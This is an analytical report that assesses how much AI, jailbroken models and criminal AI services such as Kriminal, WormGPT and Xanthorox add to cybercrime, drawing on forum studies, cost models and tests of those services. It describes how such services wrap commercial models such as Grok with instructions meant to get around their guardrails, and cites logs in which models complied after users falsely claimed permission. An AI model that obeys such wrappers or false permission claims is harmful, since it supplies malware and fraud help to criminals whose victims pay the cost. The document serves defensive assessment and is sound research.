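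News reports tend to make cybercrime look more technically difficult than it is. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that victims and others have incentives to describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, even when it is routine. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attacker was highly skilled. Hughes and colleagues add that new classes of attack rarely come from the criminal underground, which mostly adapts what academics, security companies and governments have developed. Assessors who rely on press accounts may therefore overestimate how much technical skill a crime needed, and so overestimate the value of a model that supplies it.

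Ransomware is an important exception, at least in its early years. The first well-known example, the AIDS Trojan, appeared in 1989, but ransomware became common only decades later. *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* attributes the delay largely to the difficulty of writing ransomware that worked. Many criminals chose encryption that experts could reverse, so victims could recover their files without paying. Even criminals who knew the right method had many chances to make a mistake that ruined the attack. Cryptocurrency also arrived during this period and made ransoms easier to collect, so the timing alone can't show how much of the delay was due to code. But a good coding model in 2005 might have added more to ransomware than the same model would today, when an affiliate can get working software for a share of the proceeds.

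### How a kind of cybercrime grows

A script describes how offenders commit a crime at one time, whereas the limiting step may change as the crime spreads. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, compare cybercrime to entrepreneurship and divide its growth into six stages. Ransomware illustrates them fairly well:

1. **Preconditions** make the crime possible. Ransomware needed victims who depended on their files and a way for them to pay a stranger.
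2. **Barriers to entry** keep most people out. At first, one of these was writing encryption that experts couldn't undo.
3. **Pathways to scale** turn a few successes into a business. Ransomware groups began supplying their software to affiliates, and as the NCSC report puts it, advanced knowledge of computing was no longer necessary.
4. **Bottlenecks** slow the expansion. Once many people could obtain the software, a group still needed capable affiliates, access to victims and ways to launder the money.
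5. **Weak defenders** allow the crime to continue. Companies may have no usable backups, and police may be unable to arrest suspects abroad.
6. **Saturation** eventually stops the growth, for example when rival groups compete for the same victims.

An AI model could matter at any of these stages, but for different reasons. Help with coding lowers a barrier to entry, so it should most increase crimes that are still rare because few people can write the software. Where criminals already sell the software as a service, that help mostly competes with existing suppliers, so a model would have to ease one of the later bottlenecks to cause much growth. A crime close to saturation has little room to grow, however cheap it becomes to commit. Defenders may also use AI.

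In a summary on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers say that cybercriminals, unlike ordinary businesses, can't raise venture capital and have to pay for new products out of profits. They describe this as running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Costs that come before the first victim pays are therefore a bigger obstacle than equal costs taken from the proceeds. A model that saves $2,000 of development at the start could let someone launch a scheme they couldn't otherwise afford. A $2,000 cut in a launderer's commission would come too late to help with that.

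### What a cheaper step saves

For offenders who already commit a crime, a simple formula gives a first estimate of what AI would save them. If one step accounts for a share *s* of the total cost, and AI makes that step *k* times cheaper, then

new total cost = (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

where the old total is 1. The first term is everything that AI leaves unchanged, and the second is what remains of the cheaper step. Computer scientists will recognise the formula as a version of Amdahl's law, which gives the time saved by speeding up one part of a program.

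Suppose that coding is 10 per cent of the cost of an attack and AI cuts the cost of coding to a tenth. The attack then costs 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91 of the original, a saving of 9 per cent. If AI instead cuts the cost of hands-on intrusion work to a tenth, and that work is 60 per cent of the total, the attack costs 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original, a saving of 54 per cent.

| Step's share of total cost | Saving if twice as cheap | Saving if ten times cheaper | Saving if free |
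|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 54% | 60% |

A model can't save more than *s*, the step's share of the total cost, however good it is. Halving the cost of the largest step in the table saves three times as much as making the smallest one free. An assessor with limited time should therefore put more effort into estimating *s* than into working out whether *k* is 10 or 100.

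Code can be a small share of what a crime costs. A card thief might spend $50 on malware and use the stolen cards to order goods that resell for $1,000. If the person who receives and resells them keeps half, as in the advert that Hutchings and Holt quote, the thief's total cost is $550. Making the malware ten times cheaper would save $45, or about 8 per cent, while persuading the reseller to accept a 40 per cent share would save $100.

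However, a small cut in costs can produce a large increase in profit. Savage gives figures for a spam business in which direct costs took 70.8 per cent of revenue and indirect costs 12.8 per cent, leaving a profit of 16.3 per cent. If AI could do all the work behind the indirect costs at a tenth of the price, which is a generous assumption, total costs would fall by only about 14 per cent. Profit, though, would rise from $16.30 to about $27.80 on every $100 of sales, an increase of around 70 per cent. The higher profit might attract new spammers, whose competition would eventually push it down again. An assessor therefore needs to know the profit margin as well as the cost share to predict how much more crime would follow.

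### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a cheaper step works as well as before, but a model may also change how often the step succeeds, and the success rates of the steps multiply together. Suppose that ransomware attackers get into 40 per cent of the networks they try, that their software works properly 95 per cent of the time, that 25 per cent of those victims pay and that the attackers launder 80 per cent of the payments. They end up with usable money from 7.6 per cent of their targets (0.40 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.80). Perfect software would raise this to 8 per cent, while doubling the rate of successful break-ins would raise it to 15.2 per cent.

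A step can therefore be cheap and still be the limiting one. Suppose a malware campaign costs $2,000, including $109 for a crypter. A free crypter would save about 5 per cent under the cost formula. But if a crypter that disguised the malware better raised the share of attempted infections that antivirus programs missed from 30 to 60 per cent, and nothing else changed, the campaign would infect twice as many computers for the same money. An assessor should consider how often each step fails as well as what it costs.

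The limiting step can also change. Each month, a ransomware crew might be able to prepare software for 100 victims, break into 20 networks, negotiate with ten victims and launder eight payments. Even if every victim paid, the crew could complete only eight attacks a month, and writing software ten times faster would not change that. Laundering ten times as many payments would raise the total only to ten, because negotiation would then be the limit. A tool that improved any one step tenfold would therefore add at most 25 per cent, while one that improved all four tenfold would allow 80 attacks a month.

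So a finding that code wasn't the limiting step in 2011, or even in 2021, can't settle what a current agent adds. Prices may also shift. If models made stolen passwords more plentiful, money mules could demand a bigger cut, and part of the benefit would go to them rather than the thieves. Whether AI can also make it easier to persuade people or move money is a separate question with its own evidence.

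The formula may not apply to novices. It starts from what an offender already pays for a step, but a beginner who can neither do the step nor find anyone to sell it to them pays nothing, because the missing skill stops them from committing the crime. Cornish drew on a distinction between knowing facts about a task and knowing how to do it, which comes with practice. A chatbot mostly supplies facts, but an agent may remove the need for practice, at least for steps done on a computer.

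The number of new offenders a jailbroken model creates depends on which steps each would-be offender can't already do. Suppose 1,000 people would like to steal passwords for money. Of these, 100 can get hold of working malware and 50 can turn stolen passwords into cash. If the two abilities are unrelated, about five people have both (a tenth of the 50), and a model that gave everyone working malware would raise the number of capable offenders from five to 50. But if the 50 who can cash out are experienced criminals who already know where to buy malware, there were 50 capable offenders to begin with and the model adds none. The proportion of people who can do each step is the same in both cases, so an assessor also has to find out whether the people who lack malware have everything else they need.

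## Reading underground forums for signs of adoption

Underground forums show outsiders how would-be offenders try to make up for the skills they lack. Members ask for help, sell tools, complain about ones they have bought and argue about new technology. Hughes and colleagues searched this material for discussions of AI from November 2022 to December 2025, and later extended their data to July 2026. Dupont and colleagues read 163 conversations from the first seven months of 2025. Both teams found a lot of curiosity about AI but little sign that it had changed hacking by the end of 2025.

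Forum posts show what people discuss, but an assessor wants to know how much uplift a tool provides. People who discuss a tool may never use it, and even a whole trade may adopt it without anyone earning more.

### Finding the relevant threads

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, for 13 terms. Some, such as "OpenAI", were almost unambiguous, but "model" and "prompt" are everyday words. The search returned every thread with at least one matching post, 808,526 in all. They then removed the threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This cut almost nine in ten and left 97,895. They had searched broadly because they planned to filter the results, but the unfiltered count would have greatly overstated interest in chatbots.

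A program that groups similar texts found 122 topics among the remaining threads, and Hughes and colleagues identified 11 of them as about AI. Others covered subjects such as welcoming new members. The AI topics never had more than 100 threads a month, but this figure is probably too low because the program forms a topic only if it finds at least ten similar threads, and it leaves the rest ungrouped. On six boards devoted to AI, it left 43.7 per cent of threads ungrouped. These could easily include a new criminal use of AI that only a few people had discussed.

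Dupont and colleagues used a search tool from Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, to find discussions of AI and its malicious uses. The search returned 12,707 threads, and they kept one in 78. They left out long lists of free AI tools, threads on AI-generated pornography, and threads on AI investment schemes that looked like attempts to swindle other criminals.

Hughes and colleagues also tried using a language model to choose threads for close reading. The model had separate labels for threads where people said AI had helped them overcome a barrier and threads where people said it had changed how they worked. A trial on 100 threads looked acceptable, so they ran the model on the whole collection, which took four days. It labelled 106 threads as about overcoming barriers and 244 as about changes in practice.

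Those counts are worthless as evidence of uplift. When the researchers read the threads the model had picked out, they found that about 80 per cent were relevant to AI, but that the model had almost always chosen the wrong specific label. The trial could not have revealed this, because it contained fewer than five threads with the two labels that mattered most. A label that applies to one thread in a thousand will usually be missing from a random check of 100. Anyone using a model in this way should check a few dozen threads from each label.

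The model also tended to select long, detailed discussions of "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. Hughes and colleagues say these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. They also read 300 threads chosen at random and 300 spread across the topics, and found that other uses of AI were much more common. The model's selections still made up four-fifths of the 3,203 threads in the combined sample, so a subject's share of that sample is a poor measure of how common it was on the forums.

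### What programmers and beginners got from AI

AI mostly saved time for people who could already program. One forum member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading and sorting emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked. Many of the success stories came from members' legitimate jobs or hobbies. Even when the software was for crime, AI usually helped with ordinary programming. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a language model discovering a new vulnerability or making remote-access malware harder to detect.

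Much of this help needs no jailbreak, because a request to fix an error message looks the same whoever sends it. Some of what AI adds to cybercrime would therefore remain even if nobody could jailbreak a model.

Beginners got less out of it. Forum members said that users had to know enough programming to spot errors and ask for the right correction. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware using the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that if malware developers really worked like this, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. Ready-made scripts were still the usual choice for tasks specific to cybercrime, and sellers often gave these scripts away once they became less effective.

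Beginners also came to the forums for company. Members complained about posts written by chatbots, and one pointed out that anyone who wanted to talk to a chatbot could do so elsewhere. Long threads about criminal AI services contained little practical advice. Hughes and colleagues compare these threads to other ways newcomers act out being a hacker, such as installing an operating system that hackers use. They conclude that reports have overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching hacking, because people learn it partly by joining a community.

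This conclusion is less certain than the one about coding. Someone who is happy to learn alone from a chatbot has little reason to join a forum, so forum data over-represent people who want company. Researchers would have to interview offenders or look at the prompts they sent to models to find those who learn alone.

### Spam, bots and romance scams

Hughes and colleagues found much clearer adoption in schemes that make a little money from each of very many attempts. One example is search spam, in which people create web pages, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertising. From 2024, forum members complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites. Many responded by using language models to produce more pages. Others generated ebooks to sell, often earning only a few hundred dollars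 a week. Even these schemes needed human work, because Google penalises pages that look automated.

These trades depended on automation long before chatbots, and they can tolerate mistakes. A spammer loses almost nothing if one page in a thousand has a clumsy paragraph, but a single error can stop malware from running.

Adoption did not necessarily make the spammers richer as a group. If they all double their number of pages and Google sends them the same total number of visitors, each page earns half as much, and search users have twice as much spam to get through. A spammer who gave up AI would earn less than the others, so AI gives each of them uplift without raising their combined income.

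People who run social media bots used AI to make automated accounts seem more human. They already knew how to space out a bot's actions and add random delays so that platforms wouldn't detect the bot, and AI-generated text added more variety. Hughes and colleagues regard hiding automation as a core cybercrime skill that still takes considerable human effort.

Some romance scammers, and some people who pose as someone else to sell sexual chat and pictures, tried to use AI to talk to more people at once. Others used it to hold more convincing conversations with a few, or to pass identity checks on social networks. One seller described answering messages in a cloned voice and appearing on video with a false face for customers who wanted proof.

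Some of these scammers also thought that they were losing potential victims to companion chatbots, and that those who remained had become more suspicious. One member advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise this and charge more. Dupont and colleagues may have missed part of this trade because they excluded threads about AI-generated pornography.

The forums contained much less about deepfakes in commercial fraud. Members mostly repeated news stories, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups do this work elsewhere.

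### How far AI had spread by July 2025

Dupont and colleagues interpreted the threads they studied using diffusion of innovations, a theory the sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the 1960s to explain how new ideas and technologies spread. In this theory, a person learns that an innovation exists, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then confirms or reverses the decision. Most forum threads about AI belong to the early stages, when people are asking what a tool does and whether it is any good.

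Rogers also argued that an innovation spreads more easily when it has a clear advantage over what people already use, suits their needs, is easy to understand and try, and produces results that others can see. Criminals can easily try a chatbot, often for free. The results are harder for others to see, because successful fraudsters have good reasons not to publish the details. AI might therefore spread slowly among criminals even if it works.

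The theory divides adopters by how early they take something up. The first 2.5 per cent are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent are early adopters, the next 34 per cent are the early majority, the next 34 per cent are the late majority, and the last 16 per cent are laggards. Dupont and colleagues judged that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in mid-2025, confined to a small core of innovators. They based this on what people were discussing. To measure adoption, they would have needed to know how many cybercriminals there were and how many of them used AI.

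They sorted the content of the threads into six themes:

| Theme | Share of coded content |
|---|---|
| Misusing mainstream AI tools | 24.4% |
| Buying and selling criminal AI tools | 22.8% |
| Concerns about AI | 17.6% |
| New criminal uses | 15.2% |
| Curiosity and general discussion | 12.0% |
| Tutorials and learning | 8.0% |

The table measures how often each theme came up, so it doesn't mean that 17.6 per cent of cybercriminals have concerns about AI. More than half of the largest theme was about jailbreaking, which suggests that people want to jailbreak models but also find it difficult. The new uses included practising a scam call with a chatbot, suggesting replies to call-centre staff while they talk to a victim, and having an agent negotiate a ransom. Dupont and colleagues found such ideas more promising for fraud than for malware.

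About half of the concerns were doubts about whether AI worked. Members said that generated code was full of mistakes and that models couldn't handle complex tasks. Some admitted to a less flattering motive, and one malware developer wondered whether these criticisms were an attempt to protect a job. A smaller group worried about security. They believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one advised others to write every prompt as if they were sitting in an investigator's office. They also distrusted criminal AI services, which they thought might be police traps or might secretly copy the stolen data that customers entered.

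A criminal who wants privacy can run a model at home, but forum members thought such models were much weaker than commercial ones. Legitimate programmers don't have to choose between quality and secrecy in this way. An estimate of what a criminal gives up to use a model should include this trade-off, along with the subscription fee and the time spent on repairs.

### Whether real gains would have produced a market

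Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that would set up servers, manage networks of infected computers, run denial-of-service attacks or handle cash-out. Until the end of 2025 there was almost no discussion of using agents for the logistics of cybercrime. The study's most important argument is that if these tools had been giving criminals large gains, somebody would have been selling them, or at least selling guides and help.

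There are good reasons to take a lack of forum discussion seriously as evidence of low adoption. Earlier cybercrime tools created a trade in help and configuration, and sellers had a strong incentive to advertise AI successes because the subject was fashionable. The same forums were also full of practical advice about using AI for search spam, which shows that reading them can detect adoption.

One objection is that the best criminals don't use open forums. Hughes and colleagues accept that they can't see private groups or people who don't post publicly, but argue that major gains elsewhere should still have spread to the forums. Dupont and colleagues add some evidence, because their sample included forums that vet new members. Two of these supplied 73 of the 163 threads (45 per cent), and some of their members were also sceptical of AI. But members of a vetted forum are still talking to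 strangers, and an organised gang can keep its methods private.

The discussion may also have moved to Telegram or Discord. Hughes and colleagues respond that forums remain some of the largest active markets. Dupont and colleagues' data don't settle whether the discussion has moved, because all 163 of the selected conversations came from forums, even though Flare monitors more than 87,000 Telegram channels.

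Successful users may keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that forum members may share common knowledge but withhold whatever gives them an advantage. This is more plausible for someone running a profitable fraud than for someone selling tools, who has to tell customers what the product does. The lack of a market is therefore better evidence about tools for sale than about private use.

Some posts come from undercover accounts run by police and security companies, whose analysts have to post regularly to be believed. Dupont and colleagues don't know how many such posts are in their data. An analyst who wants to learn about criminal AI would ask about it, so these accounts probably make criminals' curiosity about AI look more common than it is.

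Hughes and colleagues' own evidence suggests another explanation for the missing market. When some members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others told them to use agents from legitimate companies. People sell help with tools that are hard to use. If an ordinary commercial agent does the job, criminals need only an account, and the forums had a lively trade in resold accounts. Beginners' complaints in 2025 suggested that the tools were still difficult, but the argument that a missing market means little adoption will weaken as agents get easier to use.

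A simple calculation shows how much the missing market should change an assessor's mind. Suppose the assessor starts by thinking it equally likely that AI has or hasn't brought criminals large gains. If it hasn't, there is a 70 per cent chance of seeing no market, because hype might produce one anyway. The chance of seeing no market if the gains are real depends on who has them:

| If AI has brought large gains, they went to | Chance of seeing no market | Probability of large gains after seeing none |
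|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forum members | 20% | 22% |
| Users of agents that need no extra help | 50% | 42% |
| Closed gangs | 65% | 48% |

The last column is the chance of no market with gains, divided by the sum of that chance and 70 per cent. The inputs are invented, but they show that the same silence can be strong evidence about ordinary members and almost no evidence about closed gangs. The University of Edinburgh's headline announcing the Hughes study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, is therefore too broad. The forum evidence supports it only for people who use the forums, and only up to the end of 2025.

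A decline in discussion is harder to interpret than an absence of discussion. Talk about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods worked and people no longer needed to discuss them. Talk about criminal AI services also declined, from early 2024, but they found no significant evidence that those products had been useful. Researchers need to read the earlier threads to tell whether people stopped talking because they had succeeded or because they had given up.

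### The forums since January 2026

Dupont and colleagues' data and Hughes and colleagues' original sample both predate the agents of 2026, so Hughes and colleagues searched again up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads. Their collection had grown to 175,290 threads, which is an average of about 11,000 new threads a month, up from 2,600 before. Use of AI may not have risen as much, because the archive may also have expanded and a thread counts even if it mentions AI only once.

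From January, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming in large numbers, much as legitimate developers did. They still used it mainly for the ordinary code that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Some members announced that they had finished a program with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it, so writing code was evidently not what held them back.

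Agents had also begun to appear, mostly to run bots and do dull administrative work. Members talked more about phone farms, collections of real phones that make automated accounts look like separate people. Hughes and colleagues now say that disruptive adoption is mainly in logistics and automation, particularly running bots and writing the messages that begin a scam. In 2025, they had found almost no discussion of agents for logistics.

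Hughes and colleagues use two scenarios as lower and upper bounds, and each should leave different signs on forums. Under Vibercrime, where only the programming changes, forums should fill with poor-quality tools whose makers don't understand the code. Under the Stand-Alone Complex, where agents replace the chain of suppliers, sellers should be offering packages that run most of a crime, and the packages' owners should be fighting over the same infected computers, servers and customers. The threads from early 2026 look more like Vibercrime, with many complaints about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain. The automated bots are a modest step towards the Stand-Alone Complex.

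Security companies have since reported more of the market that was missing. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire or work with people who can use AI for crime. Recruiters who had looked for programmers or scammers were now advertising for prompt engineers. Other posts advertised resold access to models, voice bots for fraudulent calls and a marketplace said to use machine learning to sort stolen company data. Sophos didn't test the products. It notes that sellers promote AI features even when they add only convenience, as with a version of an established hacking tool that could now connect to Claude.

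*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an autonomous hacking tool is on sale on criminal forums. It runs on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and charge the cost to an account, so the victims pay for the computing. This is close to what Hughes and colleagues had expected to see if agents were useful. However, an advert is only modest evidence of success. With the same invented figures as before, a market would appear 80 per cent of the time if ordinary members had made large gains and 30 per cent if they hadn't, so seeing one would raise the probability of large gains from 50 to 73 per cent. Hughes and colleagues also noticed more fraud in 2026 among people claiming to resell access to Claude, so some sellers in the new market may be delivering nothing.

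Other industry figures are harder to use:

- According to Gibson (2026), in *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream*, the security company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. That is over 100 times the number of threads Hughes and colleagues collected in nearly four years, even with their loose search terms. The two counts cover different sources and may define a discussion differently, and neither is a count of users.
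- Pogorelec reports that Bitsight, another security company, saw talk about AI agents rise by 67 per cent. An increase from three threads to five would also be 67 per cent, so an assessor needs the starting number.
- The cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs gave AI use in crypto crime a score of 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024, according to Faridi (2026), in *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime*. The score is the company's own index and doesn't mean that 54 per cent of these crimes involved AI.

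In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggested a more useful measure, which is the share of criminal products whose sellers say they use AI. Sellers have no reason to hide this, and a share, unlike a count, doesn't rise just because a forum gets busier. Dupont accepts that advertising isn't adoption. An assessor could get closer to measuring adoption by checking, for a sample of the adverts, whether buyers left reviews, came back or asked for refunds.

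Prices may show effects of AI that don't appear in discussions of it. In 2026, members of the forums Hughes and colleagues studied reported falling prices for software services and less freelance work. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes similar fears on the forums that Sophos monitors. Suppose a programmer who used to charge $1,000 for a job now does it with AI for $600. The customer saves $400 without using a model. A trial that compared a jailbroken model with hiring this programmer would not count the saving, because AI had already made the alternative cheaper.

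Prices could also fall because more people are offering to do the work. The University of Edinburgh reports that many forum members fear losing their legitimate IT jobs to AI, which could push them and others towards crime. AI would then increase cybercrime through unemployment, and no guardrail on a model could prevent that. An assessor could distinguish the two explanations by recording the price of the same service every few months, along with how many people sell it and how quickly they deliver. Faster delivery by the same sellers would suggest AI was saving them time, while a growing number of sellers who worked no faster would suggest more people were looking for work.

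## Testing jailbroken models and criminal AI services against what they replace

To find out what a criminal AI service adds without relying on its adverts, somebody has to test it and compare the results with those of the kit or programmer it is supposed to replace. Researchers have bought and tested these services but have rarely made that comparison.

### What the buyer gets

In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown analysed Kriminal, a chatbot marketed to criminals. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that Kriminal has no model of its own, although its seller says it is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". Kriminal passes each question to commercial models, mainly Grok, with standing instructions meant to get around their guardrails, and sells the answers.

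The evidence that the service uses Grok is fairly good, because the website's code lists Grok and the chatbot said it was Grok when the researchers asked. The code also lists Claude, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that nothing else confirms this and that the code doesn't show how the seller got access.

Kriminal's website listed more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users. If those figures are true, the average user had sent about eight messages. At the advertised price of ten cents each, the messages would have earned the seller about $1,840 in total. Such light use looks more like people trying the service out of curiosity than criminals relying on it.

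Other services follow the same pattern. Xanthorox costs $300 a month, and its seller says it runs on private computers. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, concluded that Xanthorox probably relays requests to one or more mainstream models, such as Google's. They found no criminal group running a competitive model it had built, which makes sense because training a model costs far more than misusing an existing one.

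Nytheon AI may be an exception. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Supercharges Attacks in Cybercrime's New 'Fifth Wave'* reports that Nytheon's seller promotes it as a blend of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) running on the seller's own machines. But Xanthorox's seller made a similar claim, so an assessor shouldn't accept this one without a technical examination.

Some sellers have admitted that their services add little. Hughes and colleagues quote people claiming to have developed one well-known service, who said it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same or better results with a public jailbreak. Some of its customers may have paid to avoid opening an account with an AI company in their own name.

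### The first systematic test

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic test of these products in *Malla*, using 2023 data. Their headline figure of 212 combines 14 services on sale with 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public sites where users can post a chatbot made from an existing model and their own instructions.

The researchers found the 14 services by searching 13,353 listings on nine criminal markets and forums. They asked each seller for a free sample and, if they didn't get one, tried to buy access. They ended up with nine working services, two of them free. Three other sellers took their money and sent nothing, and one refused to sell, apparently because the questions sounded like a researcher's.

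Three of their ten payments therefore bought nothing. Ten payments are too few to establish a fraud rate, but if 30 per cent were typical, a buyer would pay for 1.4 services on average to get one. FraudGPT was one of the three, and Cisco Talos also found that its seller had no working product.

WormGPT, another of the three, received 84 payments worth $28,325 at its cryptocurrency addresses in less than two months. Sales figures therefore show demand for such a product but don't establish that buyers received one that worked.

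Lin and colleagues gave each working service 31 tasks, three times each. They checked whether the code compiled, meaning that the computer could turn it into a program, and whether it passed VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products. They also checked whether phishing emails were readable and got past a spam filter. These are the results for the seven services with prices in dollars:

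| Service | Price in 2023 | Code compiled | Code compiled and passed VirusTotal | Email readable and passed spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 63% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 52% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 52% | 67% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 19% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 21% | 13% |
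| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. DarkGPT cost about 1.6 cents a message, and 63 per cent of its answers to coding tasks passed both checks, so each usable answer cost about 2.5 cents. A usable answer from FreedomGPT cost about 48 cents, or 19 times as much.

Even these modest scores probably overstate the services' abilities, because the tasks came from screenshots in the sellers' own adverts. The 198 public chatbots had a different advantage, because the researchers included only those that had already produced at least one valid answer to such a task.

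Two security professionals read 30 pieces of code that had passed both checks. They found that four were harmless even though they compiled, and that the other 26 had a malicious purpose, such as stealing browser cookies or deleting files. But passing VirusTotal once is a weaker result than a good crypter provides, because antivirus companies haven't yet seen a newly written program.

The services did much worse on tasks with a definite test of success. Lin and colleagues asked for code to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre program, and installed the program to test the code. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. On a training site full of deliberately weak programs, seven of 39 exploits succeeded. Some services could therefore produce a textbook attack but not adapt it to a real target.

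The phishing test came closest to measuring uplift, because it compared AI-written phishing with the kind it would replace. The researchers showed 83 people in the United States real messages, AI-written phishing and phishing that criminals had used before chatbots were common. Participants identified 78 per cent of the AI-written emails as phishing, but only 69 per cent of the older ones. For websites, they identified 73 per cent of the AI-written ones and 58 per cent of the older ones.

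So in 2023 a criminal who replaced existing phishing material with these services' output would probably have fooled fewer people. But participants were suspicious in general, and flagged more than a third of the genuine emails too. They didn't see sender or web addresses, which often reveal phishing. The AI-written emails relied more on urgent demands for personal details, perhaps because the adverts' prompts had asked for them.

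### What has changed since 2023

The services that Lin and colleagues could identify ran on GPT-3.5 or models of similar age. Only four of the nine were still available by March 2024. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the models they used, a risk that buyers of malware kits don't face.

In late 2025 Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4, one of many products to reuse the name, and KawaiiGPT, which is free. WormGPT 4 wrote a working script that encrypted a computer's PDF files. KawaiiGPT wrote a script for moving between computers inside a network, but the script logged in as a legitimate user, so an attacker would still have needed a stolen password or something similar. Unit 42 described the code as basic. It published examples without success rates, so its results can't show how much the services had improved.

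A service that resells a mainstream model improves whenever the provider releases a better one, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to what a wrapper around a 2026 model can do. The problems with unreliable sellers and short-lived products are more likely to have persisted, since they don't depend on how good the models are. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) still describes many of the smaller brands as temporary rebrands or scams.

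An assessor repeating the test today should give the same tasks to a criminal AI service, an ordinary account with the same underlying model, and a rented kit. Comparing the service with the ordinary account would show what the jailbreak adds, and comparing it with the kit would show whether the service offers anything better than what criminals can already rent. The service could easily do better than the ordinary account, which refuses some of the tasks, and still do worse than the kit.

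### Prices beside kits and programmers

Most of the prices that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 are between $10 and $300 a month:

| Service | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | ThreatDown, August 2026 |
| Three unnamed or partly named services | $30 to $200 a month | Group-IB |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month or $220 for life | Unit 42, late 2025 |
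| Other services using names such as WormGPT | €60 to €100 a month | The Record, 2025 |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Ciancaglini and Sancho, end of 2025 |

The security company Group-IB says these sellers copy legitimate software companies by offering subscription tiers and customer support. Private installations cost more, and The Record reports one priced at €5,000. WormGPT 4's lifetime access costs less than five months of the ordinary subscription. A seller who expected to be in business for years would be unlikely to offer that price, so lifetime access will probably last only a few months.

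Lin and colleagues called the 2023 services a cheaper way to get malicious code because they cost between $5 and $199, while a worm (malware that spreads by itself) was on sale for $399. But the worm was a finished product, and Lin and colleagues didn't test whether any service could write an equivalent one. The $199 service, one of the three that never arrived, would also have cost $398 for two months.

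A better way to compare these services with a programmer is by the hours of work they save. The Conti gang paid its main team about $1,870 a month, or roughly $11 an hour. At that wage, a $50 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves about five hours of work a month, and a $300 one if it saves 27. For a gang that would otherwise pay its own crypter developer $5,000 a month, the $300 subscription needs to save only about ten hours. So these services can be worth buying even if they do only a small part of a programmer's job, as long as a programmer does the rest.

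The AI services have much less of a price advantage over existing subscriptions. Many cost about as much as the $109 crypter subscription described earlier, so someone who only wants to keep malware hidden would save little by switching and would have reason to do so only if the AI service worked better.

The closest competitor to a criminal AI service is an ordinary AI account. Rapid7 describes a growing trade in stolen accounts and API keys. Hughes and colleagues found forum members looking for cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits, and others seeking help to get around bans. Reliable prices are scarce, but a stolen account should usually cost less than a legitimate subscription because the owner or provider may shut it down at any time. A buyer might pay more after being banned, or to avoid giving their name.

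If an ordinary AI account can do the task, as it can for much generic programming, a criminal AI service adds almost nothing beyond it, even if both are far cheaper than a programmer.

### Whether guardrails slow criminals down

Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails were making it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime at scale. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were becoming hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many switched to sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which don't change after release. But those models were slower, needed more computing power and gave worse answers.

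*Dark AI* (2026), a report by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, found a similar preoccupation. It analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI, and over 77 per cent were about ways around the restrictions of public models. Discussion rose sharply in December 2025 and January 2026, after several companies had released new models. The amount of discussion suggests that the restrictions obstruct some users, though the posts don't show how many eventually got around them.

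Slow adoption alone doesn't show that guardrails work. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* found that criminals were taking up AI more slowly than legitimate companies, but attributed this to how cybercrime evolves. Criminals content with their existing kits would also have been slow to adopt a model with no guardrails.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from logs that Cisco Talos found on attackers' machines in 2026. In these logs, models complied after users simply claimed to have permission, and some users switched to uncensored models when a model refused. A later section covers the logs in detail.

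Both sets of evidence can be accurate, partly because they cover different people. Someone who has found a working jailbreak has no reason to ask for one, so forums over-represent people who haven't, while logs from attackers' machines over-represent people who got far enough to launch an attack.

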